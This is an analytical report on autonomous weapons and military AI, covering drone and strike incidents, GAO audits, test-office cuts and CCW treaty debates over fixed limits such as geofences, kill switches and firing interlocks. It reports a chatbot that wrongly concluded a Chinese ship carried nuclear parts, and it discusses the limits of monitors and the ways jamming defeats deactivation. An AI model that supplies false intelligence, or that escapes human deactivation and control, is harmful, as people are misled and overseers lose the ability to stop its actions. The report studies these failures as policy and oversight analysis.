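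It is also unclear whether the enemy jammed the link or the operators cut it deliberately. The lost-link rule in the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 would have prevented these attacks if the drones had followed it, because no operator had selected the targets. But if Ukrainian forces wanted drones that keep attacking when jammed, the drones worked as intended.

A Russian case has more physical evidence behind it. On July 6, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation into the attack. Ukrainian specialists who examined wreckage from this drone and others found cameras and a small Nvidia computer, but no antenna that would have let an operator steer. The drone had flown in a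 group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

The drone's computer was unencrypted, so the specialists could see the terrain images that kept it on course and the code for recognising targets. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer, but from photographs of two other drones. Most of the remaining evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with the drone's owner. The lack of an antenna and of radio signals makes autonomy likely, but no independent party has published an examination of the drone that killed the three people.

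The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators chose the petrol station and sent the drone there. Its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, was to choose the exact target on arrival. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there before reaching the tanks. The detector may therefore have worked properly, and the fatal error was in the flying. Hitting the tanks as planned might have killed more people.

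The news reports call the drone fully autonomous, but whether it was under US definitions depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, an operator selected it and the weapon was arguably semi-autonomous, although nobody could call it back. If the target was a tank, the drone selected it without an operator, which would make the weapon autonomous.

The drone had at least one preset limit, its programmed course. A geofence around the station would not have helped much, because the building was close by. An interlock that kept the warhead safe until the drone was about to hit a tank might have reduced the blast. A no-fire zone around petrol stations would have protected people far better, but the people who launched the drone had chosen a petrol station as the target. A deterministic control can keep a weapon within the limits its owner sets, but it does not protect people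 the owner is willing to endanger.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iranian forces. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts then identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have.

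President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was to blame. The military had not released its investigation when Bloomberg published its accounts, and most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and The New York Times. Their accounts agree that the targeting data were out of date.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. In 2019, an analyst noted changes at the site in a digital tool. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the tool was not connected to MIDB, the official targeting database. Analysts reviewed the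 building several more times, but nobody corrected the database, which still listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

The role of AI is less clear. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven built by the software company Palantir. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. This would be the second form of automation bias, in which people assume that no warning means no problem. According to The Free Press Journal, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding errors in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

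War on the Rocks reports that an algorithm identified the school as a target. That claim goes further than Bloomberg's accounts, in which the wrong entry had been in the database for years before the war. In The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, Tyler Saltsman, who runs a company that sells AI to the military, blames a model trained on old data, but retraining a model wouldn't have corrected the database. In the same article, Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project points out that US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of bad map data, with no AI involved.

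A fixed rule that filters out every address on the no-strike list would probably have failed to exclude the school. MIDB is the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, according to the revised US targeting doctrine. A filter that relied on it would have checked one entry in a faulty database against another, so the same error could have affected the filter even if it was deterministic and correctly programmed.

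A limit on the age of the evidence would have had a better chance. Targeting officials reportedly used imagery that was seven years old. A computer could block any target from a strike list if its latest image was more than, say, 90 days old. That rule checks only a date, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what the building is. It would not have identified the school, but it would have forced someone to obtain a new image, which someone would still have had to examine properly.

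Such a rule would take a lot of staff time. Starting in 2017, US intelligence staff took more than a year to update several thousand targets in North Korea. In Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and commanders who want to attack at that pace would probably ask for exemptions. It would take less work to compare each target automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and have a person review any discrepancies. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that check for inconsistencies, and one person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some.

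The military also had human checks. Its doctrine includes target vetting, in which officials review the intelligence and any new imagery, but describes it as an "optional process". Central Command vetted targets before the campaign, but the wrong entry remained. Officials also said that the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, whose staff the department had cut, had not reviewed the Minab site. Software could make both reviews compulsory by blocking the release of any target without two signatures, but people could still do the reviews badly.

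A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the work of the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was fighting Iran, its forces received an intelligence report that wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and found that the mistake came from a chatbot. CNN first reported the incident in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

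Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* sets out the steps that CNN's sources described:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the conclusion into the format of a standard intelligence report.
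4. The report went out to the military.

The third step added no evidence, but it made the claim look more reliable because officers are used to trusting reports in that format. Unlike the language models in simulated crises, this chatbot could be dangerous without recommending an attack, because it supplied a false fact to people who then decided how to respond.

CNN's account rests on anonymous sources, and neither the US Defense Department nor the regional command responded to its questions. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, or what the ship was really carrying. One source called the report "entirely false", which is hard to assess without knowing the cargo. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that it is also not known which checks the report had passed before it reached the people planning the operation.

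A person caught the error by taking a second look. Officials had time for this because a cargo ship takes hours or days to get anywhere, while the Patriot crew had a minute. But the check came very late, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that any rule required it. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that officials told CNN the government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce.

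A fixed rule can control what happens to a claim about a ship's cargo, even though it can't determine whether the claim is true. The reporting software could block an AI-assisted report until it contained the original manifest and the name of a second analyst who had compared the two. It could also label the report as AI-assisted for readers. The US Defense Department already treats AI-written code as "unverified input", and it could treat AI-written intelligence the same way. The second analyst might still sign without reading. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that some officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to work fast.

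### The cases compared

The last column of the table lists controls that might plausibly have helped. Nobody has tested any of them against the events.

| Case | Cause | AI component? | Control present | Control that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad missile criteria and a broken IFF | No, the rules were fixed | IFF check and the crew's decision | Criteria based on Iraq's missiles, or a no-fire corridor |
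| Ukrainian drones, 2026 (one developer's claim) | Attack without a link, possibly intended | Yes | None reported | A ban on selecting new targets after losing the link |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | The drone failed to get around a building | Yes | Programmed course | A no-fire zone that the attackers didn't want |
| Minab school, 2026 | Outdated database entry | Yes, but its part in the error is disputed | Optional vetting and human approval | An age limit on imagery, or a comparison with public maps |
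| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Yes | A late human check, which worked | A compulsory comparison with the manifest before release |

A fixed rule contributed directly to the harm only in the Tornado case. In Minab, the most obvious fixed rule would have relied on the same faulty database as the target list. The age limit and the no-fire corridor look more useful because they rely on a date and a position, which a computer can check without deciding whether something is hostile.

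### Why the cases give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of uses. Both are known for the Patriot, which is unusual. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in a month of 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000 sorties, although many of those sorties probably never came near a battery. Patriots also engaged nine missiles that month, so two of their eleven targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The first rate measures the risk to a friendly pilot, and the second measures how far a crew could trust a decision to fire.

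For the 2026 cases, the number of comparable uses is secret or unknown. Maven helped prepare a campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets on its first day, but the public doesn't know how many of the other targets had outdated entries. A strike on an empty building that the database wrongly listed as a barracks would attract much less attention than a strike on a school. Nobody outside Russia knows how many autonomous drones its forces have launched.

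Chatbot use can be roughly estimated, but there is no figure for errors. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's AI platform, entering tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million led to a false intelligence report, 20 million prompts would produce 20 false reports. The public knows of one such report in detail, and it may not have come from that platform. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no number.

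The known cases are also a biased sample. The Tornado belonged to an ally that held its own inquiry, the enemy recovered wreckage from the Zaporizhzhia drones, and people who knew about the Chinese ship talked to reporters. A failure that kills only enemy soldiers, or destroys the weapon and its records, may never become known. Watts notes that even when an attack is public, outsiders generally can't verify what part the operator played in authorising it.

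This bias probably makes fixed rules look worse than they are. An inquiry follows when a rule labels an allied aircraft as a missile, but an interlock that stops a drone from firing at a bus may leave only a line in a maintenance log. Armed forces could correct some of this bias by counting how often each control intervened and how often the intervention was correct.

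## Audits of whether programmes follow the rules

Outsiders can't see the maintenance logs that would show whether an interlock works, so they depend on auditors with access to classified programmes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published three reports relevant to military AI between April and October 2026. They cover how the Defense Department buys, tests and oversees these systems, but GAO did not itself test whether a drone would stay inside its geofence.

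### Ten projects out of 378

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, compares AI projects with six "tenets" of responsible AI from a 2021 memo by the deputy secretary of defense. The tenets call for oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. They are weaker than Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

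In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the US defence department and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 AI projects, and its officials thought the real number was probably higher.

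| Subject | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said their project's did not |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| An oversight body set out in guidance | Nine had one or had begun to create one |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

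The four officials who had found no risks are a greater worry than the six who had identified some, because any system that picks out targets carries some risk in combat and it was the officials' job to identify it. Czyz said that some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain why the four had found none, as well as some of the "don't know" answers.

The four answers about requirements are harder to interpret because two news reports describe them differently. KJZZ reports that the requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that no requirement matched them. Either way, suppliers build what the requirements list. If the department wants the patrol drone's detector monitored in service but leaves that out of the requirements, the makers can fulfil the contract with a drone that records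 nothing.

The detector needs monitoring most, but somebody also has to check that an interlock's sensors still work and that nobody has replaced its software. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 covers monitoring, but most of the 378 projects probably never go through that review.

GAO warned against generalising from these ten projects. Taking one from each organisation gives variety, but it counts a small agency as heavily as the Army. Even a random sample of ten projects would be too small to support firm conclusions about the rest. If three of ten officials in such a sample didn't know whether monitoring would happen, the share across the department could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

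The answers are also officials' own descriptions of their work. Whether a project follows the six tenets does not determine how well its controls work. A project could satisfy all six and still have a geofence that fails when the drone is heavily loaded. The survey can establish that some offices had not settled basic questions about their own systems, since officials had little reason to invent that.

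The department changed its standard for responsible AI during the audit. In January 2026, after the survey had closed, it stated in its new AI strategy that responsible AI should use models free from supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use. A project could now count as less responsible because its supplier had imposed such restrictions.

Bot Mutiny also reports two complaints from the survey. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified networks, where much of the most dangerous work presumably happens. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. An engineer who can't inspect a supplier's detector can still check a geofence if it is separate from the detector and the supplier provides the geofence's code.

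### The responsible-AI office

A 2023 memo gave the department's Responsible AI Division ten posts, including one for an ethicist. As of February 2026, only three were filled. The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In August 2025, the department had moved the office from the deputy secretary's authority to that of the under secretary for research and engineering.

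Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, defends the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it lets the office work faster and concentrate on delivering AI to the forces. That may be true, but faster delivery also gives three people more projects to advise on.

The armed services and agencies do most of the work and use the division for guidance and shared tools. Because the division doesn't run the projects, its vacancies don't by themselves make any weapon unsafe. The division's working council, where the services and agencies compare problems, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties during that period that working together would have eased.

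GAO recommended giving the council a charter that defines its duties and meeting schedule, and addressing the division's staffing. It also suggested that Congress order the department to carry out older recommendations. One of these comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which found that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce.

The department agreed to both new recommendations by email. KJZZ reports that it had carried out neither by October 22, but that was only eight days after publication, too early to conclude much. The agreement on staffing is hard to reconcile with what officials had told the auditors about the vacancies. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment. In September, three Democratic senators wrote that they feared the department was putting adoption ahead of governance, according to Military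 Times.

### What the department asks of suppliers

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) is stronger evidence than the survey because the auditors read contracts as well as interviewing officials. They examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, covering 44 contracts and other agreements. Four of the purchases were military: an Air Force chatbot, targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle, an Army project for AI infrastructure and testing, and Maven. GAO chose these four from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to get a mix of types, so they aren't a representative sample either.

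Maven's officials said the department first funded the programme without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. They then found that they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They have since been adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts, and gave several companies small contracts to try out their products before making larger commitments.

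Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed had trouble deciding how to test AI, both before and after signing a contract. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal tests don't yet exist. This is a practical argument for deterministic controls, because their requirements are easier to turn into tests. A tester given the requirement "never closes the firing circuit without two valid messages" already knows what to try. But "finds armed trucks reliably" means little in a contract until the two sides agree on the trucks, the weather and the acceptable number of mistakes.

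In a civilian case from the study, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assesses storm damage from aerial pictures. FEMA officials noticed that the model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record for other buyers. FEMA extended the contract by a year and later retired the system. Without such a record, a military buyer could miss a warning that a detector trained in forests may make errors in a desert.

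None of the four agencies, including the Defense Department, required staff to record such lessons. All four agreed to change their policies.

On another purchase, FEMA used an existing contract to save time and then couldn't require the supplier to test the product after the award. Military buyers in a hurry face the same temptation. If they need the right to test the patrol drone's interlock after every update, they have to include it in the contract from the start.

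GAO also concluded that agencies are often better off buying AI as a continuing service than as a finished product, because models need regular assessment and correction. A service contract for the patrol drone should let the supplier change the detector without changing the interlock, so that the interlock's verification remains valid.

### The cuts to the test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major US weapons under realistic conditions. The armed services carry out the tests, and the office gives Congress an independent judgement of the results. Congress created the office more than 40 years ago, partly because of concern that the services were testing their own weapons inadequately.

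In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. His memo, the Defense Department's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the fielding of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports an expected saving of $300 million a year.

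Estimates of the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing office vary with the starting figure. The office had 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and Hegseth's order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, a cut of about half. Authorised civilian posts fell more steeply, from 126 to 30, according to Scanlon's summary of a GAO review, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

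Scanlon reports that the office had 45 positions by September 2025 and that the list of programmes it oversees has shrunk from 265 to 173. Each person now has nearly four programmes to follow, up from just under three, and the order also ended their contractor support. The office covers only 15 of the about 110 programmes that the department is developing by faster routes, so the patrol drone could easily be one it doesn't cover.

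Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that former senior defence officials accepted that cuts to the US military's testing office might get weapons to troops sooner. They feared losing an evaluator with no stake in the result, since a service that has spent years on a weapon wants it to pass. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save and will put troops in danger. That is plausible but hard to check, because a fault the office misses today may take years to appear.

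An earlier GAO audit, covered in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, recommended other ways to speed up testing, such as bringing testers in sooner and testing repeatedly during development, as leading companies do. The department fully accepted seven of the audit's 13 recommendations. For the patrol drone, a tester who joined at the design stage could point out that the interlock reads the detector's label before anyone built the interlock.

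Outsiders can also see less of the office's work, because in 2026 it took its public reports offline and restricted them to readers with a department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, since a report on when a geofence fails would help an enemy make it fail. But the law requires the office to publish its annual reports, according to the article, and the office could remove the sensitive details and still publish whether a weapon passed.

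### What an audit of fixed rules would examine

An audit of AI projects can easily overlook an interlock, because an interlock contains no AI. The YFQ-42A crash came from the autopilot, not the "AI pilot". Auditors who want to know whether a deterministic control works would have to start with the control and trace everything it connects to.

| What to examine | How to check it on the patrol drone |
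|---|---|
| Requirement | Find the boundary, time limit and release conditions in the contract, with figures |
| Independence | Trace every input, and confirm that the AI component can't rewrite the geofence or reach the firing circuit |
| Installed version | Compare the software on drones in service with the version that engineers verified |
| Assumptions | Measure braking and delay with the heaviest load, and compare them with the figures in the proof |
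| Response to attack | Send false positions, and firing messages that are forged, incomplete or out of order |
| Record in service | Count the interventions, overrides and waivers, and judge how many interventions were correct |

Auditors could check little of this with a questionnaire. They can read the contract in an office, but most of the other checks require the aircraft, engineers and somewhere safe to fly.

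Logs that show no geofence interventions are also ambiguous. The planner may have kept the drone inside the fence, or the monitor may have stopped working months ago. Auditors can check which by deliberately sending the drone toward the fence, with the missile removed and a safety pilot ready to take over.

Auditors wouldn't have to inspect every drone. If they picked 60 at random from a large fleet and found the verified software on all of them, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the fleet carried something else. This would only work if the units being audited had no say in which drones were picked and no time to reload the software before the inspection.

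Britain's Nimrod review came closer to this kind of audit than GAO's survey did, because Haddon-Cave compared the safety case with the aircraft's actual dangers, though only after an accident that killed 14 people. To make that comparison before an accident, auditors would need the authority to ground a drone for a day and the technical staff to test it. The test office would be an obvious source of such staff, but it has lost nearly 80 per cent of its budget.

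## Legal argument over which limits on force can be written as fixed rules

The patrol drone could pass every check in such an audit and still attack the wrong people inside its strip. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs whom it may attack there and already applies to autonomous weapons. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing whether these weapons also need their own rules, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Much of the disagreement is about how far the law's duties can be turned into limits set before an attack.

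### What the law requires of an attacker

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target, reduce civilian harm and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. The law also protects fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and forbids orders to leave no survivors, known as denying quarter.

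| Duty | What a fixed rule can enforce | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | An area, a time limit, no-fire zones, a list of target types | Whether this truck or person is a lawful target now |
| Proportionality | A maximum warhead size, or a cap on expected civilian deaths | Whether the harm is excessive for the advantage |
| Precautions | An age limit on imagery, a waiting time, an abort command | Which further steps are feasible |
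| Sparing those who surrender | A ban on targeting people at all | Whether someone has given up |

Proportionality is the hardest of these to write as a fixed rule. Suppose an attack on a truck would probably kill two civilians. If the truck carries spare tyres, the harm is plainly excessive. If it carries rockets that its crew is about to fire at a barracks where 200 people are asleep, the harm probably isn't excessive. A cap of two civilian deaths allows both attacks, and a cap of one blocks both. To separate them, the rule would need a number for military advantage, which depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that day. A cap of zero removes the need to weigh harm against advantage, but it blocks some lawful attacks, and the drone would still have to use its detector to count the civilians.

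A list of target types works better for objects that are military by nature than for objects whose use changes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, wants to restrict autonomous weapons to the first kind, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily. The bus is a lawful target only during its military use, so a list written in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. The patrol drone's "armed truck" is hard to classify because a pickup with a machine gun bolted to it is a converted civilian vehicle, and it becomes an ordinary civilian vehicle again when somebody removes the gun.

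### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires each party to determine, before using a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Türkiye is not a party either, and it insisted, according to a United Nations transcript from September, that each state conduct reviews only according to its own obligations.

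Fixed rules help legal reviewers, who can treat them as part of the weapon. A lawyer who would reject a drone that searches for and attacks trucks anywhere might approve one whose hardware confines it to a strip of land without houses.

Retraining is harder to cover with a fixed rule. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, shows the United States and France both listing the review of modified weapons as unresolved. A hash comparison reveals that a detector's weights have changed, but every retraining changes them, so a rule requiring a new legal review after each change would require one every few weeks. Under a looser rule, somebody has to judge which changes matter. The negotiators had the same difficulty with changes to a weapon's mission settings. India asked what separates a substantial modification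 from any other, and New Zealand proposed "materially modified" to catch small changes with real effects. The chair adopted "material", which is no easier to program than "substantial".

### Armed men who drop their weapons

Suppose the commander has allowed the patrol drone to attack armed men as well as armed trucks. It finds four men with rifles well inside the strip. They see the drone and drop the rifles.

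Neither the geofence nor the time limit blocks an attack, because the men are inside the fence and an hour remains. If the release interlock needs two messages from the operator, the drone can't fire by itself, and an operator with a clear picture can watch what the men do next. If the commander gave permission at take-off for the drone to fire, the only remaining control is the list of target types. It blocks the attack if the detector changes its label from "armed man" to "unarmed man". That may save them, but the rule depends on the missing rifles and doesn't check whether the men have surrendered.

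Under the 1977 protocol, a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender is protected as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Dropping a rifle is good evidence of this intention but not proof. The men might have dropped their rifles to run faster, and an attacker may generally still fire at fighters who are running away. They might also need both hands to lift a wounded comrade. Another man might surrender with his hands up and his rifle still slung across his back, and the detector would correctly label him armed.

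A rule against firing at anyone who isn't holding a weapon blocks some lawful attacks. It would protect a man with a rifle slung on his back only if the detector could tell that rifle from one in his hands. Fighters would soon learn to lay their rifles down when they heard a drone and pick them up after it had gone, and the commander would face pressure to drop the rule.

The limit that Wan and colleagues proved for monitors shows how often such a rule could prevent lawful attacks. Suppose the camera separates surrendering men from men the drone may lawfully attack with a score of 0.6 out of 1 (an invented figure). The share of surrendering men the drone fires on and the share of lawful targets it spares must then add up to at least 40 per cent. If it fires on no more than 1 per cent of surrendering men, it must hold fire against at least 39 per cent of the men it could lawfully attack.

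Timing is a separate problem. A missile flying at 200 m/s takes ten seconds to cover two kilometres, and the men may drop their rifles two seconds after launch. Unless someone can steer the missile away, it will hit them, whether a pilot or an autonomous system fired it.

The ICRC proposes forbidding autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against surrendering fighters. A rule that keeps people off the target list is easy to write, and it protects the four men unless the detector mistakes them for a truck. But if they have just climbed out of an armed truck and are standing beside it, the truck is still on the list, and a missile aimed at it would kill them.

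### The main positions

The ICRC and the campaigners want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people, bans those whose effects nobody can adequately anticipate and limit, and restricts the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) argues that control over a weapon is meaningful only if the people responsible for it find its effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

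Accountability is one of their better arguments. The chair of the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some states see a gap because the law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. If the patrol drone kills men who have surrendered, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that anyone intended it. A breach of a fixed limit is easier to prove. If permission to fire expired at 14:00 and the log records a launch at 14:10, either the control failed or somebody overrode it.

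The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session on September 1, records the American case at length. The US delegate described control and human judgement as parts of complying with existing law that have no legal status of their own. The US directive similarly leaves the "appropriate" level of judgement open. He said that weapons have contained automated controls for decades and that these carry out judgements people made earlier. He also wanted states to be able to choose measures that suit their circumstances. This last point is strong because a time limit that suits a patrol drone could be useless for a ship's gun or a sea mine.

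Russia added that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm war does. The strongest argument for this claim is that a drone has no life to protect, so it can wait and look again when a frightened soldier would shoot. If a machine did identify targets better, the duty to take precautions might favour using it. But Russia gave no figures, and better identification would not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers hit the wrong target in 4 per cent of attacks and a drone does so in 2 per cent. If the drone's low cost leads a commander to order 300 attacks instead of 100, the number of wrong targets hit rises from four to six. The claim is a reasonable objection to a complete ban on autonomous weapons, but a poor one to a geofence, because a geofence does not make the detector less accurate.

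Another view, attractive to engineers, is that fixed limits are enough if a person approves the mission. In Geneva, the Czech delegation similarly argued that people can exercise judgement before deployment by setting the permitted targets, area, duration and stopping conditions, and need not do so again before each attack. It also insisted that people must make the legal assessment themselves rather than hand it to another autonomous system.

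Ireland had warned earlier the same day that a judgement made once, before activation, becomes less meaningful the longer the weapon operates. If the commander approves a two-hour patrol while the strip is empty, and families start fleeing through it after 90 minutes, the drone's limits stay the same.

The most sceptical position is that no technical fix can make a system safe if nobody understands it. One reply is that nobody can inspect a soldier's brain either. The law requires attackers to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, which they can sometimes do without explaining how the weapon works. But a soldier can understand an order, notice when it no longer fits the situation, and face trial for what he does.

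Both disputes depend on what could happen inside the limits. If a weapon is allowed to attack for ten minutes in a stretch of sea that only enemy warships enter, even a bad choice of target is likely to be lawful, and approval of the mission may be enough. On a road that civilians use, the weapon has to distinguish lawful targets from everyone else, and neither the geofence nor the earlier approval does this.

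### The proposed limits and the controls that match them

In 2023 the CCW's expert group agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*). The drafts that states debated in September 2026 were more detailed. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists most of the limits in the table.

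| Proposed limit | Control on the patrol drone | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical area | Geofence | False position signals |
| Duration | A clock that cancels permission to fire | Somebody has to choose a short enough time |
| Types of target | List of permitted labels | It relies on the detector |
| Number of engagements | A counter in the firing circuit | It doesn't check whether any single attack is lawful |
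| Only people may change targets and mission settings | Memory that the AI component can't write to | The drone can't adapt when its link fails |
| Ability to deactivate | Stop command | Jamming |

The patrol drone falls within the text's definition of an autonomous weapon. Before the group adopted the definition, the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, and that choosing targets within a category counts. A hard-wired interlock that waits for the operator would arguably take the drone outside the definition, but an order not to use its autonomous mode would not.

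A counter that limits how many times a weapon can attack is among the simplest controls an engineer can build, and the patrol drone effectively has this limit already because it carries only one missile. The chair nevertheless proposed deleting the limit on the number of engagements, because states disagreed about whether it was needed alongside a limit on scale. Egypt objected that it was one of the few quantifiable and verifiable safeguards in the text. The Czech Republic answered that a weapon facing many incoming threats may need to fire many times in a short period. That is a good argument against setting the same limit for every weapon, but a commander could still set a high limit for a ship's gun and a low one for a drone. Italy feared that the limit would lead to more weapons. A force could replace one drone allowed 100 attacks with 100 drones allowed one each, so a useful limit would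 have to cover the whole operation.

The argument about deactivation was partly about engineering. Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Germany thought "throughout" might imply constant direct control, and India said that timely deactivation may not always be possible.

Engineers could meet much of Ireland's concern with permission to fire that expires. The drone might be allowed to fire for five minutes at a time, and only a new message from the operator would renew the permission. If the enemy jammed the link, the permission would lapse, and no attack could begin on a judgement more than five minutes old. But the enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming it. Türkiye wanted weapons to keep enough autonomy to complete their missions when communications fail, which this control would prevent. The drone could also still kill the four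 men if they dropped their rifles one minute after a renewal.

### How the passage on human judgement changed

Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On September 1 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed "control and human judgement" because some states objected to putting "human" directly before "control". He added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly.

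The new order matters for deterministic controls because a geofence might now count as the control. Egypt warned that states could treat a weapon as compliant based on technical mechanisms alone, with human judgement as an afterthought. The United States welcomed the change and pointed out that the group had never agreed on the term "human control". Peru accepted the new order but refused any wording that would let the system itself exercise control.

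The chair kept revising the text for the rest of the week. On September 3, according to the United Nations transcript, he removed a paragraph because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and a weaker verb might have diluted existing obligations. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt partly with manufacturing.

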